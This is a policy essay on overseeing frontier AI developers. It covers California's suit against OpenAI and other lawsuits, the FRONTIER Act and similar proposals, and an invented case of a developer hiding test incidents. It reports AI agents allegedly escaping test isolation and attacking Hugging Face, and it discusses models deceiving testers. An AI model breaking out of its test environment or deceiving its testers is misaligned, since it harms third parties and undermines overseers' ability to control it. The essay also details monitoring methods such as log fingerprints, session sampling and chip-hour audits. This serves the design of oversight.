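The laws listed on the complaint's first page do not include SB 53, and the 2025 agreement is not listed there either. The unfair competition law suits the state better in some ways. It covers any false promise, including those in the stronger Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI allegedly broke by not monitoring its tests continuously. It also lets a judge order changes, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine.

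The complaint shows how little the state had learned through the agreement. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Under the agreement, OpenAI was already supposed to give his office timely information before regular meetings. If his account is accurate, those meetings did not give him what he needed. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That may be a fair objection to Bonta's choice of defendant, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

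Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state wants an injunction (a court order to do or stop something), an end to the alleged nuisance, the surrender of improper gains, and a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million, which is less than OpenAI's average revenue for one day.

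OpenAI may not have to surrender much in gains either, since it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The injunction is therefore the most important part of the case. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or keep its monitors running, and could hold it in contempt if it disobeyed. But the case is at an early stage, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. Models and testing methods may change several times before a trial.

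### The other lawsuits

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over a different matter, according to the Associated Press. They say ChatGPT has harmed children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, also names Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of gains and an injunction.

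These cases could change how ChatGPT talks to the public, and losing in several states could cost OpenAI a lot of money. But they have little to do with how the company tests unreleased models, so a judge who found that ChatGPT endangered teenagers would have no obvious reason to order better isolation for hacking tests.

On November 12, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits also rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

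An order like that would cap the whole industry, and the nonprofits face serious obstacles to getting one. California's attorney general can bring an unfair competition case on behalf of the public, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the practice. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem. The nonprofits would then have to show that developing advanced AI is itself an unlawful or unfair practice. A chief executive's warning that a technology is dangerous is evidence of the danger, but it is not an admission of illegal conduct. Judges may also leave a decision this large to legislators. The suit could still be useful if it forced the companies to hand over internal documents about the risks.

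### Has anyone asked for a monitor?

Reports of the California, Florida and nonprofits' suits do not mention a request for a corporate monitor, though California also asks for "other equitable relief", a phrase broad enough to include one. The omission is surprising in California's case, because the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing the state's investigation. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents better but did not appoint a corporate monitor, the state would depend on OpenAI to report whether it had obeyed.

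The court can go further by appointing a receiver. California's unfair competition law expressly allows this when it is necessary to prevent an unfair practice, and public nuisance cases can involve a receiver too. After a judge found former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance, the companies faced an order to pay for home repairs through a fund that a receiver would manage. That receiver would have controlled the repair money but not the companies themselves, and a judge would need much stronger grounds to put someone in charge of OpenAI's research. Appointing a monitor with access to test logs and incident records would be a far smaller step.

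A settlement may be the most likely way to get a monitor. The FTC obtained its privacy assessor at Facebook by agreement. In October 2026, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. OpenAI could offer Bonta an outside monitor in exchange for ending the suit without admitting fault. In that case, the state should choose the monitor itself, because OpenAI already has four assessors and negotiated their access.

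## Could an outside body control an AI developer's budget or commitments?

A court or a settlement could impose a monitor on a single AI company, but only after something had gone wrong there. In 2026, politicians, researchers and the heads of leading developers proposed permanent bodies to oversee the whole industry. Most of these bodies could verify a developer's claims, and a few could also stop a release, but developers would keep control of their budgets.

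### Proposals for new bodies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. He wants an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. But he would only encourage developers to budget properly for safety research.

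Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a federal agency like the FAA that could block AI releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Granting that power immediately is safer than waiting if the danger is close, though the agency would have to base its first refusals on tests that nobody had tried out.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have his proposed watchdog running before the end of the year. However, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026)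 noted that the body's enforcement powers were still unknown. If members can leave, the body will have little power over a member that has hidden something.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break antitrust law. A lawsuit accuses four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. A limit set by law would be easier to defend.

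Industry funding is another weak point. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* likens it to companies paying agencies to rate their debt, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Its three experts want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because a developer gains far more from weak standards than from slow testing equipment.

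Brundage and colleagues propose regulating the auditors instead of the developers, through a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's approval. It could supply the back-checks that AI evaluations mostly lack, but it would have no power over a developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

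The verifier could demand unredacted records and question employees. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften it first. Commerce could order a further assessment to test the findings. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had pointed out the fault and recommended an adequate remedy.

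The bill would also close a gap in California's SB 53 by requiring developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. A developer could then hardly argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was exempt.

The verifiers would have less influence than this suggests. Developers would still choose their verifiers, who would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could easily disagree about that, so the judgement would be hard to check afterwards. The bill sets penalties for withholding records or failing to respond to a report, but not expressly for rejecting a verifier's advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

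Real control begins only at that late stage. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would state what the developer must do to have it lifted. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. This power would reach further than the European Union's because an order could cover a model that a company uses only internally.

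But an order could apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though Anthropic has already trained frontier models with less. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to publish safety information, undergo audits or report incidents, and its sponsors name SB 53 as one of its targets. General laws would still apply, so California could probably still bring a suit like its current one against OpenAI.

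The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees in July. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

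An earlier bill would require the Department of Energy to test advanced models and would ban the release of any model whose developer did not comply. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, this is enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful, since $1 million is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI takes in on an average day.

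| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Verification or control? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Verification at first, then approval of releases |
| Amodei's agency | The federal government | Control over releases from the start |
| The companies' own standards body | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards, with no known enforcement powers |
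| Auditor of auditors | A nonprofit with government-approved standards | Control over auditors, none over developers |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Private firms with a federal licence | Verification |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | The Secretary of Commerce | Temporary control over development, release and internal use |
| Energy Department testing | The federal government | Verification, with a ban on release for developers that don't comply |

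The emergency orders come closest to the cap on Wells Fargo, because a developer could end an order by fixing a stated fault. But the Secretary could issue one only when disaster was near, so a company that had hidden several smaller incidents would still face little more than a fine.

### An invented case: would a fine be enough?

The following case is an illustration. Larkmoor, an AI developer with 100,000 chips, does not exist, and neither does the law that binds it.

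The law requires Larkmoor to report every loss of control over its models. During tests in the spring, its agents break out onto the internet three times. Two managers leave all three incidents out of the next report, because reporting them would delay the company's new model by 30 days while engineers repaired the test system. Larkmoor expects the model to earn $10 million a day in profit, so the company would gain $300 million by hiding the incidents.

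Suppose the regulator checks half of all reports and its checks uncover four in five hidden incidents. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a check uncovers either all three of Larkmoor's incidents or none. Larkmoor then has a 40 percent chance of getting caught.

| What happens if Larkmoor gets caught | Cost | Chance of getting caught | Average cost | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1m per incident | $3m | 40% | $1.2m | Yes |
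| Fine of $1m per incident per day, for 200 days | $600m | 40% | $240m | Yes |
| Model delayed by 60 days | $600m | 40% | $240m | Yes |
| Model delayed by 90 days | $900m | 40% | $360m | No |
| Model delayed by 90 days, but only a quarter of reports checked | $900m | 20% | $180m | Yes |

The capped fine falls far short of deterring Larkmoor. Even if detection were certain, the fine's average cost would rise only to $3 million. The daily fine comes much closer. The 90-day delay deters Larkmoor, but only as long as the regulator keeps checking.

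A delay has another advantage. Let m be the model's daily profit, t the number of days that honesty would cost, and T the length of the delay for hiding something. As before, p is the chance of a check and d the chance that it detects the omission. Hiding pays when

m × t > p × d × m × T

m cancels out of both sides, so hiding is unprofitable when T is longer than t / (p × d). For Larkmoor, the threshold is 30 / 0.4, or 75 days. The regulator can calculate this without knowing what the model is worth. To set a fine, it would need an estimate of the profit, and that estimate would most likely come from Larkmoor.

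This assumes that every day of delay costs the same. If a rival's model will make Larkmoor's worthless in 60 days, a delay cannot cost more than $600 million, and hiding becomes profitable again. A delay also does nothing to a company with no model ready to release. The penalty also works only if a company that confesses is delayed for just the 30 days it needs for repairs. If confession also led to a 90-day delay, Larkmoor would have even more reason to keep quiet.

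### Trigger and appointment

In June, a Larkmoor engineer sends the regulator copies of the missing incident records. That day, the regulator orders the company to preserve all its logs and messages, much as the judge did at WorldCom. It also holds back the new model for up to 30 days while a court considers the evidence. The regulator can't depend on the company's own reports to trigger these steps, so it accepts evidence from employees, customers or the owners of websites that the agents attacked.

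The court finds that the two managers knew about the incidents. If they had overlooked the incidents, Larkmoor would only have to correct its report and improve its logging, but deliberately concealing a serious incident leads to a control board.

The court appoints three people: a former bank supervisor, a computer security engineer and an AI researcher who owns no shares in any developer. Larkmoor can object to a candidate with a conflict of interest but can't propose its own. The board has 30 staff, funded by a fixed levy on all large developers. The court order makes the board responsible for public safety, not for Larkmoor's share price. Larkmoor's other managers stay in their jobs because the board's role is to check and limit the company, and it doesn't know how to run it.

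### Logs and chip-hours

The board first needs records that Larkmoor can't secretly alter. Every night, the company's computers calculate a digital fingerprint of the day's logs and send it to the board. The board can't learn what the logs contain from the fingerprint, but if somebody edits the logs later, they will no longer match it. This can't help with an incident that the computers never logged.

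The board's staff also read 300 agent sessions chosen at random each month. If 1 percent of sessions contain an unreported loss of control, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one session in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 3 percent. Random sampling is therefore likely to expose habitual concealment but will probably miss a single disaster, so the staff also search for sessions with unusual network traffic.

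The board looks for hidden models by checking how Larkmoor used its computing power. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Larkmoor's records account for 58.8 million chip-hours of work and 6 million of idle time and repairs. The missing 7.2 million equal 10,000 chips running all month. Those chips may have been training an unreported model, or they may have been idle because of a cooling failure that nobody recorded. The board compares Larkmoor's figures with two outside sources, electricity meter readings and bills from the companies that rent chips to Larkmoor.

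### Why control the computing budget?

A computing budget is a plan for how many chip-hours each kind of work will get. It's a better thing for an outside body to control than a dollar budget, because training a large model takes a great many chip-hours, while dollars could pay for either chips or salaries. Brundage and colleagues include computing allocation among the records that auditors should be able to see, and an outside body that approved the allocation would go a step further.

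In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. No outside body was responsible for checking whether it kept the pledge. As OpenAI acquired more chips, the pledge became a smaller share of its total computing power. Fortune reported in 2024 that, according to people familiar with the work, the research team never received anything close to the pledged amount.

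For a 90-day quarter, Larkmoor has 216 million chip-hours. Its first proposal gives 110 million to serving customers, 80 million to training new models, 20 million to other research and 6 million to safety work. The board asks what the overdue safety work would take:

- 12 million hours to monitor every agent session;
- 5 million to repeat past safety tests on a repaired system;
- 4.6 million for tests that outside evaluators choose.

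The total is 21.6 million hours, so the board sets a minimum safety share of 10 percent. Larkmoor can choose where to find the extra 15.6 million hours, as New York's mayor could choose which services to cut. Larkmoor takes them from training, which falls to 64.4 million hours.

Working out the repairs before setting the percentage makes the minimum less arbitrary. Nobody knows the right share for AI developers in general, so a legal minimum of 10 percent for all of them would be a guess.

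The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so Larkmoor will be tempted to count ordinary product work as safety work. The board therefore counts only work on the agreed list, and any unused hours lapse instead of going back to training. A minimum share can't stop Larkmoor from wasting the hours on easy tests, so the board also has to look at the results.

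New York's board had more control because it kept the city's revenue in its own fund. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to that fund is the software that assigns work to chips. Larkmoor's software blocks any training job that would exceed the quarterly budget unless the board approves it with a digital key. Because Larkmoor's own engineers maintain the software, the board still reads the electricity meters as a separate check.

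### Releases and new training

Each new model needs the board's signature before Larkmoor can sell it or use it widely inside the company. The rule covers internal use because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The board checks that Larkmoor has followed its safety framework, reported every incident the board knows about and fixed the faults that caused them. It does not decide whether the model is safe in every respect. For the delayed model, the board may not sign until 90 days after Larkmoor would otherwise have released it. The court chose 90 days to leave a margin above the break-even point of 75 days.

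Small updates go ahead unless the board objects within five days. Without such a rule, Larkmoor might have to wait a month to repair a dangerous fault. New York's board used a similar rule for contracts.

The board also limits each new training run to the number of computing operations in Larkmoor's largest completed run, and all training together must stay within the 64.4 million hours. But if Larkmoor's researchers double the efficiency of their methods, the same hours will produce a model that would previously have taken twice as many. The board therefore has evaluators test a model at intervals during training, and it can stop the run if the model reaches a danger threshold in Larkmoor's own framework. Larkmoor may not change those thresholds without the board's consent, so the board controls the company's commitments as well as its computing budget.

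### Appeal and exit

Larkmoor can appeal any decision to judges who had no part in appointing the board. The judges have to decide within 30 days, with help from a technical adviser whom neither side employs. The limits stay in force during the appeal unless the judges suspend them. The regulator had to prove that Larkmoor had hidden the incidents, but Larkmoor now has to show that its new reports are complete, much as Ranbaxy had to show that its data were genuine.

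To leave outside control, Larkmoor must meet three conditions for four quarters in a row. Its reports must include every serious incident the board finds by its own methods. No more than 1 percent of chip-hours may remain unexplained. An outside team must fail to break out of the repaired test system.

New incidents do not restart the count if Larkmoor reports them on time. If they did, the company would have a reason to hide an incident in the fourth quarter, when outside control was about to end.

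Control then ends in stages. The board first raises the training cap by a quarter. If the next two reports are accurate, the board gives up its power over releases and the computing budget, but random checks continue for another year. The whole arrangement lapses after three years unless the board persuades the court, in public, that Larkmoor still fails the test.

### Can a board keep up with the models?

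Models may change faster than a board can decide. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days. It also finds that audits of a model go out of date quickly because people keep inventing new ways to defeat its safeguards. Audits of a company's logging and access controls stay current longer, and audits of who may halt a release stay current longest. A board should therefore concentrate on the company's procedures and leave the testing of models to full-time staff.

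A cap also makes public safety depend much less on how quickly the board acts. Without a cap, a slow board lets dangerous models through. A cap prevents growth until the board decides, so delays hurt the developer and its customers instead. That is still a good reason to give the board deadlines.

Finding enough skilled people is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that expertise in testing advanced AI has increasingly moved to private companies. Amuse on X warns that if only three firms qualify as assessors and every appointment takes nine months, the shortage will have the effect of a ban. But a board for one company needs far fewer experts than a system that covers every developer, and much of the work in Larkmoor's case is bookkeeping, such as counting chips and comparing logs with reports, which security engineers and accountants already know how to do. Few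 people have the skills to judge whether a new model is deceiving its testers. If several developers hid incidents in the same year, there might not be enough qualified people to staff all the boards.

The most troubling objection is that the board may rely on records that the company itself does not understand. Larkmoor's logs could be complete and accurate, and its staff could still misread what the agents were doing. Giving the board more power would not fix that. But a limit on training works even if nobody can explain the model, and uncertainty is a reason to keep the limit in place. Control might then never end, because Larkmoor can't prove that no unknown fault exists. The exit test therefore compares Larkmoor's reports with what the board can find and does not require proof that the models are safe.

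### Secrets, rivals and relocation

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A board for one company holds much less, and it can count chip-hours and read incident records without a copy of the model. Gomez and colleagues describe clean rooms, where an auditor can read sensitive material but can't take it away, and access that expires after a set time. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose similar restrictions on the auditors who check their compliance. Such rules reduce the danger of leaks, but they make the auditor work on the company's machines, which is why Larkmoor sends fingerprints of its logs outside the company every night.

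Rivals would gain from a cap on Larkmoor, which is part of why it deters. But if customers moved to a less careful developer, the public could be worse off. The cap holds back only new models, so the board can limit this risk by letting Larkmoor keep selling its existing ones. Developers can also survive some delay. In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their standards, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

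The worry about other countries is more serious for rules that slow the whole industry. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was made, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part. A government can make testing a condition of selling in its market, but it cannot use that condition to control a model that people download free from abroad. Controlling a single company that hid incidents puts a country at much less of a disadvantage, because its other developers carry on as before.

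Larkmoor might threaten to leave. Moving its headquarters would be easy, but moving 100,000 chips and their electricity supply would take far longer, and its customers would stay where they were. The order would also have to bind Larkmoor's affiliates and successors, as emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would, so that Larkmoor could not escape it by handing the model to a new firm. Renting chips abroad is probably the easiest way to avoid the order, so the board's count has to include rented chips in every country. If Larkmoor gave up its home market altogether, the board would lose most of its power over the company.

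### Could a government misuse the power?

A government that can stop a model's release could threaten to do so unless the model gives friendlier answers about the president, or could hold back a company whose founder had funded the other party's campaign. TechCentral reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, showed that the US government could switch off the most powerful models overnight. Critics fear that a standards body would only make this easier.

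The shutdown is also a reason to define the power in law. Officials who can already stop a model informally may do so without giving reasons, and a law can constrain them somewhat. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But the Secretary belongs to the president's cabinet and could act even if the department's AI security chief disagreed. A court-appointed board like Larkmoor's is safer in this respect, provided that the court's order lists the permitted grounds for refusing a release and excludes the model's political opinions.

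Misuse can also mean too much leniency. A government that uses Larkmoor's models in its army, or relies on the company's taxes, may press the board to approve a model early. Publishing the board's reasons helps against this too, because outsiders can compare an approval with the conditions Larkmoor was supposed to meet.

### What carries over from cities, banks, drugs and aircraft

An outside body could control a developer's computing budget as control boards do a city's finances, by setting a total, checking the figures and letting the developer choose how to stay within the total. New York's rule that silence from the board meant approval for contracts but not for borrowing would also carry over well. The accounting would not, because there are shared rules for what counts as a cost but none for what counts as safety work. Unlike a city, a developer could also move abroad or lose the people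 it depends on to a rival within a month.

Bank regulation offers a model for examiners with a legal right to the records and for a cap that lasts until the company has fixed its faults. Bank regulators can also use a single number, the capital ratio, to trigger stronger measures, but AI has no equivalent yet. Chip-hours measure how much computing a developer does but are a poor measure of how dangerous the developer is, so a trigger for AI has to rest on a finding about the company's conduct.

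The FDA's treatment of Ranbaxy offers the most useful rule, that a company caught inventing or hiding data must prove that the rest of its data is sound. The rule works best when someone can repeat the tests. Proof about one version of an AI model soon loses its value, because a developer can change the model every week, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval. The FDA also limited its suspension to a single plant, but an AI developer's models share staff, code and test systems, so a board that controlled only one model would probably miss the source of the trouble.

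The FAA's stepwise limits on Boeing's production suit AI training well, because inspectors can look for new faults after each step before the next begins. But the FAA could count finished 737s, which are much alike, while two training runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities. An unreleased model can also attack another company, as happened to Hugging Face, while an unfinished aircraft stays in the factory.
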